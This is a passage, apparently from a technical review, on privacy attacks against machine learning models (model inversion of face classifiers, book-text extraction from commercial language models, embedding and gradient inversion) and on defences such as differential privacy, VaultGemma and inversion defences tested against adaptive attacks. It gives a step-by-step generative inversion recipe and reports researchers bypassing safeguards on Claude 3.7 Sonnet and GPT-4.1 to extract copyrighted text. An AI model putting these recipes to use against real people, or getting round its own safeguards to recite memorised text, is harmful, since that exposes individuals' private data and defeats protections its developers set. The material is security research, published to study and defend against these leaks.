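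*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares attacks on a model with imputation, which fills in missing values from other data without using the model. It ranks hospital records by how likely each patient is to be Hispanic and counts how many of the top 100 guesses are right. The columns show how many other records from the same population the attacker already had.

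| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Best black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Using the model's weights doubled the precision of an attacker with 50 records, but an attacker with plenty of data gained almost nothing from the model. Jayaraman and Evans found about the same risk for people inside and outside the training set, so the model mainly revealed information about the population. They still count this as a privacy risk if the attacker could not easily have obtained that information elsewhere.

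*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) adds that the imputation baseline must be realistic. Attackers often hold data from a slightly different population, and imputation from such data performed poorly for the groups most vulnerable to attacks on the model.

The objection is right about what counts as a leak of someone's record, and a developer who ignores it will try to fix leaks that do not exist. But releasing a model can still cause harm without such a leak. If a hospital's model lets strangers infer a diagnosis they could not otherwise have guessed, removing one patient's record from the training data won't help that patient. The hospital would have to restrict access to the model or leave the sensitive attribute out of it.

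### Recovering a face

An attacker can try every variant of a gene, but there are too many possible pictures to try them all, so Fredrikson and colleagues used gradient descent in their 2015 study, starting from a blank image. They attacked three networks trained on seven pictures each of 40 people. On the simplest network, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average. Crowd workers who saw these reconstructions were asked to pick the person out of five photographs or say that the person was absent. They were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. Reconstructions from the other two networks were fainter or blurrier.

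This search works poorly on larger networks, because many images raise the score without looking like anyone. In effect, the search finds adversarial examples. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced a way around this called generative inversion, which restricts the search to realistic faces. A typical attack has five steps:

1. Train a generator *G* on public photographs of other people, or download one. It turns a short list of random numbers *z* into a realistic face *G(z)*.
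2. Generate many faces, run them through the target model *T*, and keep those with the highest scores for the chosen identity *c*.
3. Adjust the numbers behind each face to raise that score, leaving both networks unchanged: *z ← z − λ · ∇L(T(G(z)), c)*. The loss *L* is low when *T* assigns the face to *c*, *λ* is the step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to *z*.
4. Repeat the third step until the score stops improving.
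5. Crop or resize the resulting faces slightly and keep those that *T* still assigns to *c*. A face that works in only one exact form has probably exploited a quirk of the model.

Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, designed a generator for inversion, to draw more useful knowledge from the public pictures. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why a generator helps. With a generator, the attack discards the parts of the gradient that would add meaningless noise, because it can only move in directions that change one plausible face into another. They also found that models were easier to invert when more of the gradient pointed in those directions.

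Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked an undefended network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. With the attack's usual settings, a separate classifier recognised the intended person in 82.3% of reconstructions. With a different loss and steps ten times larger, the rate rose to 96.9%. The same changes raised the rate on CelebA, another celebrity collection, from 45.9% to 69.5%. Testing with a single standard attack can therefore understate leakage considerably, even when the model has no defence.

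A sharp reconstruction can still be wrong in its details. The generator fills in skin, hair and ears from what it learned from public images of faces, whether or not the target model contains that information. Someone who knows the victim may recognise the face, but a scar or earring in the reconstruction is weak evidence that the victim has one.

### What each kind of access allows

The FaceScrub results depend on white-box access. An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to estimate the gradient, which is slow without a generator. Each picture in the 2015 study has 10,304 pixels, so one gradient estimate takes about 20,600 queries. At 70 milliseconds per query, a single step takes 24 minutes. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that a full reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days for either of the two more complex networks, although the simplest network took only about a minute.

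A generator makes score-only attacks more practical because the attacker changes the generator's input instead of every pixel. With 512 input numbers, a common size, the same kind of estimate takes about 1,000 queries.

In 2015, reconstruction seemed impossible to Fredrikson and colleagues if a service returned only the name of the best match. Researchers have since developed label-only attacks, and *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) cites several. One method starts from a generated face that the model already identifies as the target person. The attacker tries variations and moves in the directions where the name stays the same, which leads away from the boundary with other identities and usually towards a more typical likeness. In another method, the attacker has the model label many public faces, trains a substitute on the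 answers, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute, which may have learned only part of what the original model did.

Hiding scores therefore doesn't rule out the attack. Query limits matter most against the first method, because building a substitute can take a fixed number of ordinary-looking queries.

### Text from language models

A language model outputs text directly, so an attacker does not need to search over images. Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens, or word fragments, of a 100-token passage from a known training document. They then check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, about 38 words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this as the common setting and studies near-verbatim copies that an exact-match test would miss.

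Longer passages are harder to reproduce exactly because each additional token is another chance for error. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it reproduces 50 tokens without error 61% of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. Long passages are therefore easier to recover in short stretches.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe extracting book text from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. Settings differed between models, so the figures can't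 be used to rank the models by risk.

Most of the other books yielded 10% or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. Famous novels also appear many times in training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that extraction succeeds more often for larger models and for text repeated more in training. A private email that appears once should be much harder to recover, but earlier attacks have also extracted rare and sensitive text.

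A chatbot may still have memorized a text that it refuses to recite. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning on novels led three models to reproduce long passages from other books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that such passages come from the original training, not from the fine-tuning data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model should therefore test what the model reproduces afterwards.

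An objection like the population-pattern one applies here, because a model can complete a standard legal clause or a list of months without having memorised any particular document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that was not in the training data. It counts a passage as extracted only if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold set using the non-training text. The developer of a private model can make this comparison easily because it knows which documents were in the training data. Outsiders usually cannot, so Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which are very unlikely to arise by chance.

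### Embeddings and shared gradients

Many systems store an embedding of each item, a list of numbers that represents its content. A face recognition system, for example, may keep embeddings instead of photographs and compare each new face with them. Someone who steals the database can train a network to turn the embeddings back into images of faces. Those faces may belong to people who registered with the system but were never in the model's training data.

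*CLIP-FTI* (2025) reports that early attacks of this kind produced blurry faces and that later ones used generators to make them realistic. It describes black-box searches as impractical because they need hundreds of runs per image. That may be true for inverting a whole database, but hundreds of runs are few for an attacker interested in one person. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports that an attack called PIPE produced pictures much closer to real photographs than those of three earlier attacks. On FID, a measure of realism where lower is better, PIPE scored 17.8 and the others scored between 46.4 and 58.4.

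Text embeddings, which many search systems store, are vulnerable to a similar attack. The attacker guesses a sentence, computes its embedding, compares it with the stolen one and revises the sentence to bring the two embeddings closer. Long documents are harder to recover because an embedding of the same size has to represent more text. Operators should protect stored embeddings about as carefully as the original text.

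Federated learning creates another opening. Several participants train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their gradients, which here describe how the weights should change. These can contain the data itself. Consider a layer that computes *z = Wx + b* for a single record *x*. If *δᵢ* is how strongly the loss responds to output *zᵢ*, then

*∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ*

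Dividing the gradient for a weight by the gradient for the matching offset gives *xⱼ*. If the server receives gradients of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.18 for one row of weights and 0.20 for the matching offset, the record was exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. When a batch contains several records, their gradients are combined, and the division no longer recovers any one record.

For deeper networks and larger batches, the attacker searches for the data instead. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) describes the usual method. A server operator who follows the protocol but wants to see the data starts with a made-up record and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both until that gradient matches the one received. Recent attacks add a generator, as in face inversion, to replace information lost in the gradient. Luo and colleagues also found that participants whose data fall mostly into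 a few classes are more exposed. Impressive reconstructions do not always reflect a realistic attack. One method that recovered whole batches of detailed images depended on internal statistics about the batch that participants do not normally share.

### How researchers score leakage

| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | How often a separately trained model names the intended person | Likenesses that depend on features it does not use |
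| Face-feature distance | How close the reconstruction's features are to those of real pictures of the person | Whether other people are equally close |
| Human line-up | How often people pick out the right person | Leaks too subtle for people to notice |
| FID | How closely a set of pictures resembles real photographs | Whether any picture shows the right person |
| Verbatim match | Whether the model reproduces a text exactly | Paraphrases, and copies with a few words changed |

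A second classifier can recognise real photographs very accurately and still misjudge reconstructions. Peng and colleagues used classifiers with 96.53% accuracy on FaceScrub and 94.87% on CelebA, but reconstructions may contain patterns that the photographs in those datasets don't. A second classifier can also accept a picture that no person would recognise. Smith and colleagues found that using a different one sometimes drastically changed the measured leakage of the same pictures.

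Feature distance and the classifier's recognition rate do not always improve together. In one test by Smith and colleagues on an adversarially trained network, a stronger attack raised the recognition rate from 67.6% to 84.2%, but the feature distance did not fall below the standard attack's 0.758. Neither number alone measures how much a stranger could learn about the person.

For long texts, a single changed word would make an exact match fail. Ahmed and colleagues therefore joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, discarded those under 100 words, and divided the number of matched words by the length of the book. This measure, near-verbatim recall, misses passages reproduced out of order and short ones, such as a leaked phone number. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) discusses another gap, where output carries the meaning of training data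 in different wording. For personal data, an auditor should search for the names, numbers and diagnoses themselves.

### Auditing a model before release

A developer has an advantage over outside researchers, because they know the training data and can withhold part of it. An audit could run as follows:

1. List what would cause harm if someone recovered it, and what access each likely attacker will have. If the weights may become public, test with white-box access.
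2. Before training, set aside records similar to those in the training set. For a few especially sensitive people, also train a model without their records.
3. Measure what an attacker could infer without the model, using the amount and kind of outside data they could realistically obtain.
4. Attack the model in several ways. For faces, vary the loss, step size and starting points, and keep the target people out of the generator's training data. For text, sample many answers, since a passage that appears once in 100 answers will usually escape a single test.
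5. Check that the attack works. Add a few invented records to a copy of the training data, repeating some of them, train a test model on it and see whether the attack recovers them.
6. Score the results in at least two ways, and have people look at a sample. For text, set the threshold on the documents withheld from training.
7. Compare the results for training records with those for withheld ones and with the baseline from the third step. A gap between training and withheld records indicates a leak about individuals. If the attack beats the baseline equally for both, the model reveals a population pattern.
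8. Look at the worst cases as well as the average. One patient with a rare disease may be fully exposed in a model that leaks almost nothing about anyone else.

If an attack recovers none of 300 randomly chosen people, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, which would be 10,000 people in a training set of a million. A stronger attack could recover more, so the developer should repeat the audit when better attacks appear and whenever further training changes the model. If the model's weights are public, a later audit can only identify what has already leaked, because nobody can recall the copies.

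## Limiting leakage with differential privacy

An audit can find leaks, but it cannot rule out an attack the auditor did not try. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a single record, even with an attack that nobody has invented yet. It is a form of hardening in which the developer adds a measured amount of randomness during training.

### What the guarantee promises

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. A training procedure *M* that uses random numbers can produce many different models from each. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

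*P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

Under differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), plus a small allowance δ. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget is stricter. The training procedure has to be random. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) points out that otherwise an attacker who knew all the other records could train a model on each candidate dataset and see which model matched the real one.

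The pure case, with δ = 0, shows what a given ε permits. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that the training set did or did not contain a certain record. Seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most exp(ε), so the attacker's certainty cannot exceed

*exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε))*

This is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8, where the guarantee still holds but hardly restricts this attacker.

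The allowance δ has to be very small. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish ten records on average. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) recommends a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records, and an ε of about 1 if membership itself is sensitive.

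The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, such as querying it or publishing its weights, but it does not hide population patterns, such as the link between genes and warfarin doses.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary training by gradient descent. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch by including each record with probability *q*.
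2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to length *C* if it is longer.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σC* to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

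Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. With *C* = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). After *T* steps the total is roughly

*ε ≈ q √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ*

Developers calculate the final ε with more exact numerical methods, but the formula shows how the choices interact. Doubling the noise halves ε, while training for four times as many steps doubles it. Using ten times as many records with the same batch size reduces *q*, and therefore ε, to a tenth.

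The clipping length *C* needs tuning. A low value discards much of what the model could learn from unusual records, but a high value adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to *C*. Handling gradients one by one also takes more computation or memory than ordinary training, which needs only their sum over a batch.

Large models need very large batches. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, trained a language model with about a billion weights, using *σ* = 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Across a billion coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000 = 19,400 times *C*, or 0.04 *C* after dividing by the batch size. With batches of 1,000 and the same *σ*, it would be 19 *C*, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most *C*. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma: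 The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would choose without differential privacy.

The calculation of ε also assumes that the developer draws batches at random. Random batches vary in size, which slows the hardware down, so Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues padded or trimmed them to a fixed size and accounted for this when calculating ε. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, warns that existing training libraries make the method hard to implement correctly and implementations hard to check.

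The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data. Hayes and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, on only 500 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 93.91% without differential privacy, 91.27% at ε = 100, 89.09% at ε = 10 and 61.88% at ε = 1. They cite De and colleagues, who used the same approach with far more images and reached 94.2% at ε = 8.

### Why reconstruction is harder than membership inference

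Membership inference has to recover only one bit of information, a yes or a no, while reconstruction usually has to recover many more. Balle and colleagues turned this difference into a bound. If an attacker would succeed with probability *κ* without seeing the model, then in the pure case the model can raise that probability to at most

*κ · exp(ε)*

Suppose the secret is a number in the training data and all its possible values are equally likely. The highest possible chances of success are then:

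| ε | Certainty about membership | Recovering a four-digit number | Recovering a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 370 million |
| 4 | 98% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 18 million |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1 in 3.4 | 1 in 340,000 |
| 12 | 99.999% | no limit | 1 in 6,100 |

A privacy budget of 8 gives almost no protection against membership inference but still protects the nine-digit number well. It does not protect a diagnosis that is either positive or negative, because an attacker who starts at even odds can become as certain of the diagnosis as an attacker can of membership.

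Balle and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker knew every training record except one, as well as the model's weights before and after training. The attacker trained thousands of similar models, each with a different known picture in place of the missing one, then trained another network to reconstruct the missing picture from a model's weights. This recovered pictures from ordinary classifiers but failed against those trained with differential privacy, even when ε was large enough that accuracy barely fell. The failure is only moderate evidence of safety, because the attack also failed against ordinary models when the attacker did not know the starting weights.

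Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker more information, namely the noisy gradient from every training step. When the attacker had no prior knowledge of the picture, the attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker with a shortlist needs much less to succeed. In a second attack, the attacker had ten candidate pictures, one of which was in the training set. For each candidate, the attacker calculated the gradient it would have produced at every step and measured how well this matched the observed gradient after subtracting the gradients of the known records. The attacker then guessed the candidate with the best total match. When every record is used in every step, the correct candidate's lead grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, while the noise grows only in proportion to √*T*, so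 longer training helps the attacker.

At ε = 4 and δ = 1/100,000, this attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each step used 1% of the records, and about 32% when each step used 99%. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Hayes and colleagues calculated upper limits of about 20% and 35% for any attack in these two cases. The privacy budget was the same in both, so a developer who cares about reconstruction should calculate the limit from *q*, *σ* and *T* instead of relying on ε.

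For pictures, partial recovery can also do harm. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) calculate the smallest average error that any reconstruction must have. They calculate the maximum number of bits training can reveal about a record and compare it with how much the records vary. The result is a ratio, where 1 means the model gives the attacker no advantage over the best guess from population data alone. On the celebrity photographs in CelebA, the ratio was at least 0.51 at ε = 16, with accuracy one percentage point below that of a model trained without privacy. At ε = 8, the ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets they tested.

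A developer can calculate this ratio before training and choose how much noise to add to reach a target. However, the ratio is an average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's pictures much more accurately than it suggests. A face may also still be recognisable when the error is half that of a blind guess.

### When the secret belongs to a person

The most common mistake in applying differential privacy is to protect each record separately when the secret is about a person, who may appear in several records. If a training set contains *k* photographs of one face, an attacker can learn about the face from all of them. Replacing one photograph can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to exp(ε), so replacing all *k* can change it by up to exp(*k*ε). The person's privacy budget is therefore about *k*ε, or 20 for 20 photographs with ε = 1 each, and δ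 also grows.

The developer can limit the number of records per person, or protect each person as one unit. To protect each person as one unit, the developer puts all of a person's records in the same batch and clips their combined gradient to length *C*. This reduces accuracy. If each person has 20 photographs, a batch of 200 contains only ten units, so the same noise is 20 times as large relative to the maximum signal. The developer must also know which records belong to whom, which is easy for customer accounts but often impossible for text from the web.

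In practice, repeated secrets may be safer than the formula suggests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave four small language models the text before each secret and checked whether the model produced the secret. The table shows the fewest repetitions tested at which they could extract at least half of the secrets.

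| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | not reached | not reached | not reached |

The attacks extracted no secrets from models trained with DP-SGD, even when a secret was repeated 50 times. The formal privacy budget for a secret that appears 50 times is 250, which guarantees practically nothing, so the evidence of protection is limited to the attacks tried. Only 80 secrets were repeated 50 times, too few to rule out a true extraction rate of about 3%. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in two of the models but did not prevent it, so developers should not leave out the noise to preserve accuracy.

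Balle and colleagues note that model inversion often reveals what the records under one label have in common. In face recognition, this is the person's face. A differential privacy guarantee for each photograph may therefore do little against generative inversion.

Protecting the whole person would conflict with the model's purpose. Suppose a model trained without an employee's photographs would identify her correctly in 0.1% of attempts. With a privacy budget of 1 for the whole person, adding her photographs could raise that rate to at most about 0.27%, which is too low to be useful. A company that needs to recognise individuals has to restrict access to the model or use defences without a guarantee. Differential privacy suits tasks that don't require recognising individuals, such as estimating age from a face.

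### Privately trained language models

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy budget, ε, is at most 2, and its δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or nearly 800 words. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

Using a sequence as the unit of privacy leaves some information less protected. Long documents span several sequences, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A sequence that appears seven times has a privacy budget of about 14. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. A phone number on 100 web pages could therefore still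 leak.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on about a million training samples. They found no exact copies and none within an edit distance of 10%. All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorised a detectable amount.

The privacy came at a considerable cost in ability, as these benchmark scores show:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
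|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna consider VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training methods, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between it and Gemma 3. The large difference on TriviaQA is expected, since many trivia answers appear in few documents.

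Private models also make things up more often. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They had it write articles on the same topics and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On AI topics, that share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but with differentially private fine-tuning it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

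The private models filled gaps in what they had learned with false claims instead of leaving the missing information out. Ramesh and colleagues trace this to the noise, which makes the model spread its probability over more possible next words. The problem did not show up in the usual measure of a language model's quality, which is how well it predicts text. A hospital that fine-tunes a model with differential privacy should therefore check the model's factual accuracy separately.

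Google has also applied the method to fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* reports privately fine-tuning models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a procedure for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data and protect that data from extraction.

### Large budgets and public pretraining data

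Researchers disagree about whether a large ε should count as privacy. Bourne and Allison use a common scale that calls budgets up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable and above 10 weak. They note that only common practice and the failure of known attacks justify the upper two levels, not the guarantee itself. Supporters of larger budgets can point to the gain in accuracy and to the reconstruction bounds, which remain useful at values of ε where the membership guarantee is almost meaningless.

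The appropriate privacy budget depends on what must stay secret. On a social network where everyone can see who has an account, the private photographs need protection, and a budget of 8 or more may be enough. For a clinic's patient list, membership itself is the secret, and the same budget guarantees almost nothing. A large budget is also hard to justify when attackers can narrow a record down to a few candidates. A developer who chooses a large budget should publish the reconstruction limit for a stated attacker, along with *q*, *σ* and *T*, so that others can check it.

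The other dispute is about training models on public data in the ordinary way and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This takes much less computation and usually gives more accurate models, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues object that it can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and private fine-tuning does not remove them. People who posted something online did not necessarily agree to have a model repeat it.

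If a record in the fine-tuning data also appears in the public data, the model has already trained on it without protection, so the privacy guarantee doesn't hold for that record. Overlap between the two datasets also makes private training look better than it is. Ramesh and colleagues found that at ε = 8, fine-tuning slightly improved accuracy on science topics, whose concepts the public data probably covered, but not on AI topics that were mostly new. Good results on familiar material are therefore weak evidence that private training will work for a company whose records are very different from web text.

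Private fine-tuning is still reasonable for such a company if its main concern is its own records. It should search the public data for copies of those records where it can, and describe only the fine-tuning data as protected. If the public data contains secrets that the model must not reveal, the developer must train privately from the start and accept a weaker model.

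## Reducing leakage without a guarantee

Applying differential privacy to a whole person would defeat the purpose of a face recognition model, so developers use defences that make inversion harder without guaranteeing protection. The only evidence that these defences work comes from testing them against attacks, and stronger attacks have greatly reduced the protection they seemed to give. Operators can also limit what a model's interface returns, and developers of language models can clean the training text or filter the output.

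### What the training defences change

MID (mutual information defence) and BiDO (bilateral dependency optimisation) reduce how much a model's features depend on its input. Their designers reasoned that a model that keeps less of each picture has less to give away. MID adds a penalty to the training loss for information that the features share with the picture. BiDO adds two terms:

*loss = L(x, y) + λ₁ · D(x, f(x)) − λ₂ · D(f(x), y)*

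*D* measures statistical dependence, and *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the weight of each term. The *λ₁* term penalizes features that retain information about the picture, and the *λ₂* term keeps them informative about the label.

In TL-DMI, the developer takes a network trained on public pictures, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on the private pictures. This leaves fewer weights that can store private information.

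Negative label smoothing and RoLSS interfere with the gradient the attacker follows. RoLSS removes a skip connection, a path that carries a signal past some layers and helps gradients travel back through the network. The variant RoLSS-SSF only weakens the connection.

MIDRE blanks out random parts of the training pictures, so the model trains on fewer complete faces. Trap-MID plants a false target for each person, much like the trapdoors used against evasion. An attacker who follows the gradient then reproduces a hidden pattern instead of the face.

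Negative label smoothing needs more explanation. Ordinary training gives the correct class a label of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing with factor *α* and *C* classes changes these labels to

*y′ = (1 − α) · y + α / C*

With three classes and *α* = −0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). Training on such labels makes the model extremely confident almost everywhere. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) showed the effect on points in a plane. An attack on a model trained with negative smoothing reached high confidence after 53 steps and stopped far from any training example. With positive smoothing, the attack took 3,113 steps but ended close to the training data.

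On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing cut the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the intended person from 94.3% to 14.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%. Positive label smoothing, which many developers use to improve accuracy, raised the share on CelebA from 81.8% to 92.9%. It also raised clean accuracy by 8 points, and more accurate models tend to leak more, so smoothing itself may not explain the whole increase in leakage. Developers of face models should still check whether their training uses positive smoothing.

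### What stronger attacks recovered

Smith and colleagues tested these defences against an attacker who adjusts the attack. They compared 13 ways of training a model, using two network designs and the same two photograph collections. Nine were inversion defences, including one designed only as an experiment. The other four were ordinary training, adversarial training at two strengths, and MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of training pictures and their labels.

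They changed only the attack's loss and its learning rate, which sets the step size, and kept the same models and face generator. The standard attack's loss is chosen to keep the search moving when the model is already confident. They replaced it with either cross-entropy, the usual training loss, or cross-entropy with negatively smoothed labels, and made the steps ten times larger.

The smoothed loss counters the model's overconfidence. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the intended person's score is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the model's confidence and *q* is the label value. When *p* reaches 0.999, an ordinary label of 1 gives a gradient of −0.001, and the search almost stops. With FaceScrub's 530 people, a smoothing factor of −0.05 raises the label to about 1.05 and gives a gradient of about −0.051, roughly fifty times as large.

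The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the intended person, for the ResNet-152 network. "Strongest" means the best result among the standard attack and its two modified versions.

| Training | Clean accuracy, FaceScrub | Standard attack, FaceScrub | Strongest, FaceScrub | Standard attack, CelebA | Strongest, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
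| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
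| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 41.5% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| Anti-adversarial training (experiment) | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing and Trap-MID lost more protection than the other defences. The designers of negative label smoothing had tried a higher learning rate and cross-entropy but, according to Smith and colleagues, never combined the two and so missed the weakness.

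Most of the defences still helped. Against the strongest attack, TL-DMI and RoLSS-SSF roughly halved the identification rate on FaceScrub and lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. But the benefit depended on the data and the network. On CelebA, the model defended with MID leaked more than the undefended one. RoLSS leaked little on CelebA, but its clean accuracy was only 53.7%, compared with 84.5% without a defence, so the model had learned much less about the faces it was supposed to recognise. On the other network, DenseNet-169, 67.4% of the strongest attack's FaceScrub reconstructions from the TL-DMI model were identified.

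Even the higher figures are lower limits. A different attack, IF-GMI, identified 93.5% of reconstructions from the BiDO model on FaceScrub without any changes. The same two changes clearly improved IF-GMI only against negative label smoothing, where they raised identification from 8.7% to 53.2%.

Defences for federated learning have had similar trouble. Luo and colleagues got around five of them with attacks that took the defence into account. They also point out that randomly changing each participant's learning rate alters the length of the gradient but not its direction, so an attack that compares only directions still works. Their own method, SVDefense, keeps only the largest components of each gradient, which changes the whole gradient irreversibly. They report better protection than existing defences, though other researchers should attack it before anyone relies on it. Cryptographic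 methods that show the server only the combined gradients of many participants have a stronger theoretical basis, but they need much more computation and communication.

### Why two evaluators disagree

The results also depend on which classifier is used to score the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues ran the same saved images through a second, adversarially trained classifier. Identification under the standard attack rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for the model with stronger adversarial training and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model. Both classifiers were accurate on real FaceScrub photographs, at 96.9% and 93.3%.

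A likely reason is that the classifiers rely on different features. An ordinary classifier uses visible features, such as the shape of a nose, together with faint patterns that people cannot see. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on the visible features. A reconstruction with the right face but without the faint patterns can therefore fail the ordinary classifier and pass the adversarially trained one. The results can be reversed for a reconstruction with the right patterns but the wrong face.

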